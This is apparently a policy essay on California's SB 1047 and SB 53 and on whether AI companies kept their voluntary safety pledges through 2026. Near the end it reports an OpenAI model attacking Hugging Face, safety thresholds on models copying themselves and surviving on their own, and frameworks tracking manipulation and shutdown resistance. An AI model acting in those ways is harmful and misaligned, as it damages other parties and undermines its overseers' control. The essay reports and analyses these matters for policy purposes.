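Legally, both criticisms go too far. The final text allowed the Attorney General to seek an injunction for any violation without waiting for harm, and to seek a penalty when there was an imminent threat. Anthropic complained about this power in its letter to Newsom. Under the same rules, a court could have ordered the oil company in the comparison to fix its equipment before the spill, provided the state knew about the problem and could persuade a judge.

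The critics had a stronger argument about deterrence. A developer with a $100 million model could, for example, save $1 million by skipping a safeguard its protocol requires. Under the July version, if there was a one in five chance that the state would find out and win the maximum $10 million penalty, skipping the safeguard would have cost $2 million on average, twice what it saved. Under the final version, the penalty applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. If the chance of that was one in 1,000, the average penalty would have been no more than $10,000. Adding damages for a $500 million loss, at the same odds, would raise the expected cost to $510,000, about half of what the developer would save.

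The probabilities are invented, and a real company would also worry about its reputation, its auditor's report and employees who might go to the Attorney General. A company that intended to keep its promises would not make this calculation, but the state needs enforcement mainly for companies that would. The August amendments made it cheaper for those companies to break the law and wait for a court order.

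## Why companies that had made the pledges objected to the law

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, and all four opposed SB 1047. Many of the bill's supporters thought this was inconsistent, and some took it as a sign that the companies did not mean what they had promised. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The company publicly promised to take certain safety measures.
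2. SB 1047 would require the same measures.
3. A company that means to keep its promise loses little if a law binds it to that promise.
4. So a company that opposes the law probably wants to stay free to break its promise.

Wiener usually went no further than saying, as he did to OpenAI, that the bill asked large labs to do what they had already committed to doing. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, went further in a letter that August. They argued that AI developers, including OpenAI, had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul. They said the main difference was that developers would have to show the public they were keeping their word. Digital Trends reported that they also accused Sam Altman of hypocrisy for calling for regulation in Congress and then opposing it "when actual regulation is on the table".

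The first three steps cannot prove the fourth, because a sincere company may have its own reasons to oppose a law. The more common those reasons are, the weaker the evidence that a company opposing the bill wants a way out of its promise. Suppose a company is equally likely to mean its promise or to want a way out, and 90% of companies that want a way out would oppose the bill. If only 10% of sincere companies would also oppose it, a company's opposition raises the chance that it wants a way out from 50% to 90%. If 60% of sincere companies would, the chance rises only to 60%. These figures are invented, but the strength of the argument depends on the third step, that a sincere company had little to lose.

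### Who had promised, and what

The four large companies had made the pledges, but many of the bill's other opponents had not. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had signed neither set. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, led a coalition against the bill throughout 2024. On 6 September, CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill on behalf of 14 organisations, including the National Venture Capital Association and the California Land Title Association. It wrote that "many of our members" had supported the White House commitments, but many members had no frontier models to which the commitments could apply.

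Only four of the bill's thirteen main duties closely matched a joint pledge, and CalChamber aimed most of its criticism at the rest of the bill. It objected that developers would be liable for what other people did with modified models, that cloud companies would have to investigate their customers, and that developers would need a "kill switch", none of which the companies had pledged. CalChamber did not object to safety testing itself, and wrote that it would "even support doing something similar" to the White House commitments in California, through an executive order or a bill the following year. Its opposition to SB 1047 was therefore consistent with supporting the pledges.

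Some of its criticisms, however, did not fit the bill that the Legislature had passed:

- CalChamber wrote that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". The final version required reasonable care.
- It complained that cloud companies would have to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. It had quoted the same words in March, in a letter to the Senate from CalChamber (2024), but the final text asked whether the customer intended to train one.
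- It warned that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns. A phishing campaign would have counted only if it caused harm on the catastrophic scale that the bill required.

CalChamber's complaint about modified models had more substance. It gave the example of someone fine-tuning a model on biological or chemical weapons data that the original developer had never used. The Assembly's privacy committee had raised a similar doubt in June.

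This was also a large part of Meta's case. In a June letter to Wiener and other officials, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, argued that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent, and so discourage them from releasing models openly (Korte and Gardiner, 2024, *Big Tech and the little guy*). Because Meta publishes its models' weights, this liability would have affected it more than rivals that kept theirs private. The liability also went well beyond what Meta had promised.

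Companies did not object to every duty that went beyond their pledges. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the whistleblower protections, even in lengthy letters to lawmakers. The companies may have thought compliance would cost little, or may not have wanted to be seen opposing the protections.

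### A federal pledge as an argument against a state law

OpenAI had a different objection. In the letter of 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener that the company supported the bill's aim of developing frontier AI safely but wanted the federal government to regulate the technology. OpenAI argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security matters, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that both the states and those agencies would become less effective if they competed for scarce specialists. It also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It still saw a role for states in "targeted" policies on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

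Kwon cited the White House commitments as part of this federal approach, alongside international agreements and President Biden's executive order on AI. He also mistakenly wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the executive order and that the order "included a series of voluntary commitments". Companies do not sign executive orders, and the pledges were a separate document from three months earlier, so his description made them look more like federal regulation than they were.

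Wiener replied the same day. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, he said that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". He agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the issue, but pointed out that it had not and said he doubted it would. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) also quotes him as saying that, by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law.

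His claim about the letter is mostly right. OpenAI did not object to testing, audits, shutdown, incident reports or any other specific duty on developers. But it did criticise the bill's provisions on who would oversee developers, which gave enforcement to the Attorney General and other state agencies and created a Board of Frontier Models within the state government.

OpenAI also wrote that it shared the concerns in a letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren, but it quoted only passages about the economy. Lofgren's letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), also criticised particular provisions. She argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model its developer could switch off, and that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for misuse. It is unclear whether OpenAI meant to endorse these objections too.

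In another part of his reply, Wiener overstated OpenAI's agreement with the bill. Silicon Republic reported him as saying that OpenAI had acknowledged the bill's core provisions as "reasonable and implementable". OpenAI's letter contains no such acknowledgement. The company wrote that it supported "the intent behind some of its provisions", but it could support that intent and still think the provisions would work badly.

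OpenAI's use of the pledges is harder to defend. The White House had called them a first step, and the companies had presented them as a stopgap until regulation arrived, yet OpenAI cited them as a reason to reject SB 1047. OpenAI could say it was waiting for the kind of regulation it had been led to expect, since the White House had not mentioned state law. But nothing in the pledges ruled out state law in the meantime.

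The federal measures OpenAI listed also lacked anything like SB 1047's duties. It had endorsed three bills in Congress and said that one gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research resources, and the third strengthened the AI workforce. The executive order went further, and CalChamber's March letter described it as requiring developers of models that posed serious national security risks to notify the government and share their safety test results. But a president can revoke an executive order. The Markup reported in August 2024 that Wiener had cited the Republican Party's promise to repeal this one as a reason for California to act, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

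CalChamber made a similar argument in its *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members before their vote. It presented its members' support for the White House commitments as support for a national approach, which state legislation would fragment. Fragmentation could be a real burden, because a company that operates in every state might have to prepare different safety plans for different regulators, even if it would gladly follow any one set of rules. But in 2024 SB 1047 had no binding federal standard to conflict with, so the objection rested mostly on a prediction about what other states and Congress would do later.

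Microsoft had the best claim to a consistent preference for federal law. Its president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that a framework proposed by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley was a strong step toward regulating AI effectively, and noted with approval that it built on the White House commitments (Smith, 2023). The framework would have required developers of advanced models to get a licence, which SB 1047 did not. A company could sincerely prefer a strict federal law to a milder state one, but praising a federal proposal that may never pass commits it to much less than accepting a state bill that is close to becoming law.

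### What a sincere company could lose

The third premise assumes that a law only requires a company to keep its word. That would be nearly true if everyone agreed on what the promise meant and whether the company had kept it. But a state official could have decided that a careful company's tests were inadequate and sued the company. This was Anthropic's main worry about the July version.

After the August amendments limited penalties, the main remaining danger for companies was an injunction. A court order that delayed a launch by a few months could cost a company far more than its lawyers' fees if a competitor released a similar model in the meantime. Even a company that has done nothing wrong can reasonably fear this, although it has less reason to if courts are cautious about granting injunctions.

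The trade groups SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer technology companies, sent a letter asking for a veto, in which they agreed with a commentator who had called the bill an "industry-wide consent order" that presumed the industry's guilt. In a consent order, a company accused of wrongdoing typically accepts continuing supervision, and SB 1047's yearly audits and signed statements did resemble such supervision. But safety laws routinely apply to companies that have never harmed anyone. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told The Markup that the industry was simply not used to standards that "pretty much all other products" in America already had to meet.

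The law would also have reduced companies' flexibility. A company can change a voluntary testing method as soon as it finds a better one, but it may hesitate if it has to explain the change to a court. Meta argued that the science was not ready for legal standards. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Sherman's complaint that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and that there were no benchmarks for the safety testing it called for. Lofgren agreed that the necessary evaluations were underdeveloped, and wrote that the bill made firms follow guidance that did not yet exist, although the June amendments had already removed the duty to implement it.

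This objection is hard to reconcile with Meta's promises. By the time of Sherman's letter, the company had promised to test for the same kinds of danger and to withhold any model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds. If nobody could measure those risks, Meta could not have known whether it was keeping the second promise. The company might answer that it had promised to try, that it had until February 2025 to publish its thresholds, and that an honest attempt is different from meeting a legal standard. That answer is reasonable, but it means the pledges guaranteed less than they appeared to.

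Google's reported objections were more general. The Markup quoted the company's claim that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. According to Korte and Gardiner, Google's head of AI policy, Alice Friend, wrote that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks. None of the passages these reporters quoted from Google's and Meta's letters deals with the companies' existing promises, and the companies do not seem to have answered the argument from consistency prominently.

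A sincere company also had something to gain from the law. Careful testing takes time and money, and a company that does it can lose customers to a rival that does not. A law that binds both reduces the rival's advantage, so a company that intended to test anyway might welcome it. This supports the third premise, but only if the state enforces the law competently and competitors elsewhere have to obey it too. SB 1047 would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

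On 9 September, current and former employees of leading AI companies published a statement supporting the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes them as calling it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm and to adopt reasonable safeguards. The signers included Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on the safety of future systems, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI. They were describing what companies could do, not what companies had promised. Employees can judge well whether testing is feasible, but they would not have borne the cost of a lawsuit.

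Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the bill. He wrote on X on 26 August that it was a difficult decision, but that California should probably pass the bill. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but Musk did not mention them. He argued that governments should regulate AI as they regulate other products that could endanger the public.

### The wish to keep an exit

A company that wants to escape its promises is unlikely to admit it and will probably give the same reasons as a sincere objector. The alternatives a company would accept are therefore more informative than its stated reasons. A company worried about mistaken enforcement should be willing to accept a law with narrower enforcement, and one that prefers federal rules should support a federal law with real duties. A company that wants to escape its promises would oppose any binding law.

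By this test, Anthropic's objections look sincere, since it proposed a law that would have required it to publish and follow its own safety plan. Microsoft had endorsed a demanding federal framework, at least in outline. The evidence for OpenAI's sincerity is weaker, because none of the three federal bills it cited would have made it keep its testing promises. A year later, in *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI (2025) asked California to align state regulation with national and international standards. The request is consistent with a real preference for uniform rules, but the company's 2024 letter does not show whether it would have accepted strict ones.

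The trade groups' proposals are harder to interpret. In June 2024 BSA, which represents software companies, recommended that the bill "encourage companies to adopt effective practices" instead of prescribing them through a state agency. Companies would then have been as free to abandon those practices as they were under the pledges. CalChamber's offer to support a later bill sounds more like codification, but its *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI*, from February 2025, gives two descriptions of what the group was open to in an order or bill, "similar commitments" and "voluntary commitments." A bill that left the commitments voluntary would not have codified them. CalChamber also opposed any law that regulated AI models themselves, though the companies' main promises included testing models and protecting their weights.

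Insiders' accounts are more direct evidence of the companies' motives than their opposition to the bill. In the open letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, AI company employees wrote that companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Kokotajlo gave The Markup an example, alleging that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the required approval. He said he did not think OpenAI "should be trusted to follow their own procedures". The alleged incident came before both sets of pledges, so it did not break them. But if his account is accurate, it shows that a company's own safety procedure can fail when a launch is at stake.

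A company's leaders may fully intend to keep a promise and still want to be free to drop it if a rival pulls ahead or the science changes. The companies' opposition is therefore good evidence that they valued this freedom, but not that they planned to misuse it. Wiener's case for a law did not depend on their being insincere. In hearings quoted by The Markup, he said that nobody knows "who will run these companies in a year or five years". On this view, the law should remove the freedom even from sincere leaders, because less scrupulous successors would inherit it.

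### What the governor accepted and rejected

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, he did not mention the voluntary commitments, and he rejected several of the opponents' objections (Newsom, 2024). He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols and that the consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable". He also disagreed with OpenAI's main argument, that the state had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress failed to act.

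He argued that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill covered too much, since it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted regulation to consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and to be based on evidence about how AI's capabilities were developing.

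The first criticism is partly valid, because the amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. The second is less relevant to the bill's purpose. Whether a system handles sensitive data matters a great deal for privacy or discrimination, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a homework assistant.

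Newsom's criticism of the bill's scope would also have applied to a law that copied the pledges exactly. The White House and Seoul commitments mainly covered the most capable general-purpose models, and companies that made them agreed, as SB 1047 would have required, to assess a model's dangers before release, however ordinary its intended use. If Wiener had added smaller, specialised models to satisfy the governor, the bill would have covered many developers who had made no pledges, and it would have been harder to argue that it codified existing commitments.

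On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on an analysis of frontier models' capabilities and risks. The group included Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047.

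## Whether the pledges held without a law

Newsom's veto left the pledges voluntary. The next two years tested Wiener's warning that companies might change them under new leaders or competitive pressure. A company can break a pledge by doing less than it promised while the pledge still stands, keep it late, or rewrite it before having to act on it. Rewriting a pledge is more honest than breaking it, but anyone who relied on the old wording loses the same protection.

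### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the fullest check on the White House pledges. Two of them independently scored all 16 signatories on 30 indicators. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the pledge described. The two scorers agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

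The average score was 53%, and no company satisfied every indicator:

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 47% | Palantir |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 40% | Scale AI |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

(The paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37% each. The table follows its indicator-by-indicator scores.)

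The six highest-scoring companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, and averaged 74%. The other ten averaged 41%, though one of them, Apple, had signed only five months before the cutoff. SB 1047 was aimed at companies like the top six, so the companies it would have affected most had the best record.

Companies scored lowest on the pledge to protect model weights, with 11 scoring zero according to the paper's abstract. The average was either 17% or 23%, depending on whether Palantir scored zero or full marks, which the paper reports inconsistently. The pledge to reward outsiders for finding flaws averaged 34%, and the red-teaming pledge, one of those that SB 1047 matched most closely, averaged 35%. Seven companies had published evidence of internal red-teaming and eight of external red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that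 their red-teaming covered all the risks the pledge lists.

Watermarking had the highest average score, 92%, but that figure is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models had nothing to watermark and received full marks. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. It does not necessarily mean a company broke its promise, because most of the pledges did not require public evidence. The researchers also scored each company's flagship model, whether or not it was powerful enough to be covered by the pledges. A company well behind the frontier could therefore lose points for tests it had never promised to run. Other choices made the scores more generous. Meta's work with child safety organisations earned it a point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms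 prevents the detection of some abuse.

The pledge on public reporting is the exception, because a company can break it by not publishing a document. OpenAI had the highest total score but lost points for not reporting its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses, both of which it had pledged to report. This omission is closer to a broken promise than anything the study found on security.

Some companies had rated themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta counted its public releases of information about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

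The study cannot show how much the pledges changed companies' behavior. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined in September 2023 scored 45%. The researchers suspect that the pledges were closer to what the early group already did. If so, some of the high scores reflect what companies would have done anyway.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had until 10 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, announced that most of the original 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met the pledge. Its test was stricter than whether a company had published a framework, since Meta had published one a week before the deadline. xAI had published only a draft and did not finish its framework until August.

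Other signatories published no framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Eight of the 20 signatories at that time were not on the list: 01.ai, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight signatories without a published framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

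Ten months after the deadline, eight companies still had not published the frameworks they had promised. MiniMax and 01.ai had joined only days before the deadline, but the other six had had almost nine months' notice. A company that no longer built frontier models could argue that it had nothing to write a framework about, but it had signed the same promise as the rest. These are the clearest broken promises in either set of pledges. None of the eight was a leading American developer, however, so their failures are weak evidence of how the companies Wiener usually had in mind behaved.

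The quality of the frameworks is harder to judge. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve on 65 weighted criteria, covering how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs the process. A company that combined the best practices found in any of the frameworks would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The researchers drew their criteria partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies never promised in the Seoul text to meet that standard, so a low score shows that a framework was thin but doesn't show that the company broke its pledge.

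*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also observed that it often remained unclear whether companies followed the frameworks they had published. It identified Anthropic and G42 as having committed to commission outside reviews of their compliance. The public mostly had to rely on the other companies' own accounts.

### Late reports and early access

In April 2024, before the Seoul summit, Politico reported that several leading laboratories had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the early access to new models they had agreed to the previous November. Nick Clegg of Meta objected to companies having to satisfy a separate regime in every country. By the end of 2024, the institute had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, so those two companies kept the promise, but late.

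In 2025 the arguments were mostly about safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March without a model card, the document where developers usually describe a model's safety tests. The company told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model. Google published a card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that outside testers had checked the model. The White House pledge on reporting covers significant new public releases and makes no exception for experimental ones, so Google seems at best to have met it late.

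OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. The company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and the White House pledges covered only models more powerful than the frontier. If OpenAI's description was right, it broke no promise, but OpenAI itself decided what counted as frontier.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a report, and researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, responded that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card the following month. It had never signed the White House pledge to publish such reports and had only affirmed public reporting as a best practice in Seoul.

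All three cases depended on a word that the company could interpret for itself, such as "experimental" or "frontier". From January 2026, critics could also allege that a missing report violated California's SB 53.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. With the first revision, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the original policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, and some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. These broken promises were small, and the public knows about them because the company reported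 them.

The new version allowed six months between tests instead of three because Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led to rushed work. It also dropped the numerical safety margin, which nobody yet knew how to calculate with confidence. In March 2025 the company also dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.

A change in May 2025 is harder to explain as learning from tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) narrowed the security standard for level 3 models, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a foreign state. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting weapons advice from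 an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets around a model's safeguards) than through theft by one of a few capable employees. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic lowered the requirement just before it would have applied, since the company activated its level 3 safeguards the same month.

The largest change came with Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do by itself and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in December, says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot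 commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests no longer produced clear results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for future models. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

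The promise to delay now depends mostly on competitors. The policy describes three situations, two of which involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model.** It will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
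- **Every competitor building a highly capable model has strong safeguards.** Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if it has to.
- **One competitor adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost.** Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Under its new policy, Anthropic has not committed to delay in a close race if even one serious competitor is careless. It says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it can pause whenever it likes. But a promise to pause would have been most valuable in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay too high, which has no exception for competitors' behaviour. However, the Seoul text did let companies change their approaches if they explained why, and Anthropic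 explained at length.

The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some cases, have outsiders review it. About once a year, it has to commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than "hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met that goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

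An outside review soon led to public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's August report and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models", not on current ones. The day before the filing, the company had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

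The 2025 policy would have required stronger safeguards once a model crossed a threshold like this, regardless of what anyone else was doing. Whether Anthropic has to delay under the 2026 policy depends on its own judgment of how close its competitors are and how careful they have been.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The change was smaller than Fortune (2025) suggested in reporting that the company had dropped its earlier refusal to release any model above "medium" risk. The 2023 limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous capabilities if safeguards reduced the risk enough. The new framework requires safeguards for models that reach "High" or "Critical" capability, but it is less clear how good those safeguards must be. A critic's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*,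 found the new structure more sensible but complained that it didn't specify the level of assurance required, so that it "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI also stopped requiring tests of whether its models could be used for mass persuasion, one of the four risk areas in its original framework. It added a clause under which it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than headlines about the clause suggested, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

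The framework faced its hardest test in August 2026, after an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models meant for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold and required closer monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and said that it required stronger safeguards.

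This is the best evidence that a voluntary framework can constrain a company, since OpenAI accepted delays to its most valuable work without a court order. But an attack on another company was part of the cause, so it is hard to tell how much the framework would have achieved by itself. OpenAI also decided to rewrite the framework just as a model reached the framework's highest level. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework, and the changes it had already made were stricter than before. Whether the rewrite strengthens or weakens the company's promise depends on the final wording.

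Google DeepMind mostly tightened its framework, which was initially the most tentative of the three. In February 2025 it added recommended security levels for each dangerous capability (Google DeepMind, 2025). That September it began to track "harmful manipulation", meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). OpenAI had stopped requiring tests for a similar danger five months earlier.

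The April 2026 version introduced lower "tracked" levels, so that the company starts to assess and reduce some risks before they become critical. It also raised the security standard for misuse risks. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the higher standard adds protection against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. Anthropic had narrowed its own protection against insiders the year before. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies, notes that Google's framework describes its security measures as fully beneficial only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

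### Unreliable promises or useful learning

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who closely followed Anthropic's rewrite of the policy concluded that the company had broken its word. Some decided that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund saw value in a company being honest about a promise it did not expect to keep, but worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

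Anthropic's stated reasons closely match Wiener's 2024 warning. The company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Wiener also warned that new leaders might abandon their predecessors' promises, but that part remains untested because the same chief executives ran all three companies throughout.

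The pressure affected some promises more than others. Promises to test models and publish the results mostly survived, and Anthropic's grew. The promise to stop and let competitors go ahead weakened most. A law could help with that problem because it would bind the competitors too. In its own policy, Anthropic concludes that having third parties govern all the relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published in November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for legislation. A California law could not have fully solved the problem, since it would not have reached a foreign developer that did no business in the state.

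Other revisions look much more like the result of learning. Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stricter safeguards, but later decided that the level of ability it had chosen was too low to justify them. It reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, when it said the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". If a statute had written the 2023 thresholds into law, companies might have spent years testing for the wrong things.

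But SB 1047 set no such thresholds, and developers could have revised their own protocols. The bill would have made small mistakes more serious, because finishing tests three days late would have violated state law, even if the state could not have sought a penalty for a harmless delay. Anthropic might then have been slower to publish its list of shortcomings.

The bill would therefore have allowed most of the revisions that companies justified by better science, though with some paperwork and legal risk. It would have hindered revisions justified by competition more, because it banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk regardless of the company's protocol. The ban did not cover training, so even if Newsom had signed SB 1047, Anthropic could have withdrawn its promise to pause training a dangerous model, provided that it took reasonable care with the model it was building.

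## How later laws made companies' own safety plans binding

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill also written by Senator Scott Wiener. The new law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Wiener defended it in the same words he had used for SB 1047. His office wrote in a September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that developers such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to test their models and set up safety protocols, and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".

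In the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers declared that the major AI developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or complete enough to protect the public.

SB 53 grew out of the work of an expert group that Newsom announced the day he vetoed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains that under this approach companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and government bodies check their claims. SB 53 relies much more on companies' disclosures than on government checks.

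### How SB 53 works

The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or have started to. Fine-tuning by the developer counts toward the total, and there is no minimum cost. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

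1. write a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including the capability thresholds it uses, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally;
2. publish the framework, with redactions where necessary, and comply with it;
3. review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification;
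4. publish a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part;
5. send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
6. report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

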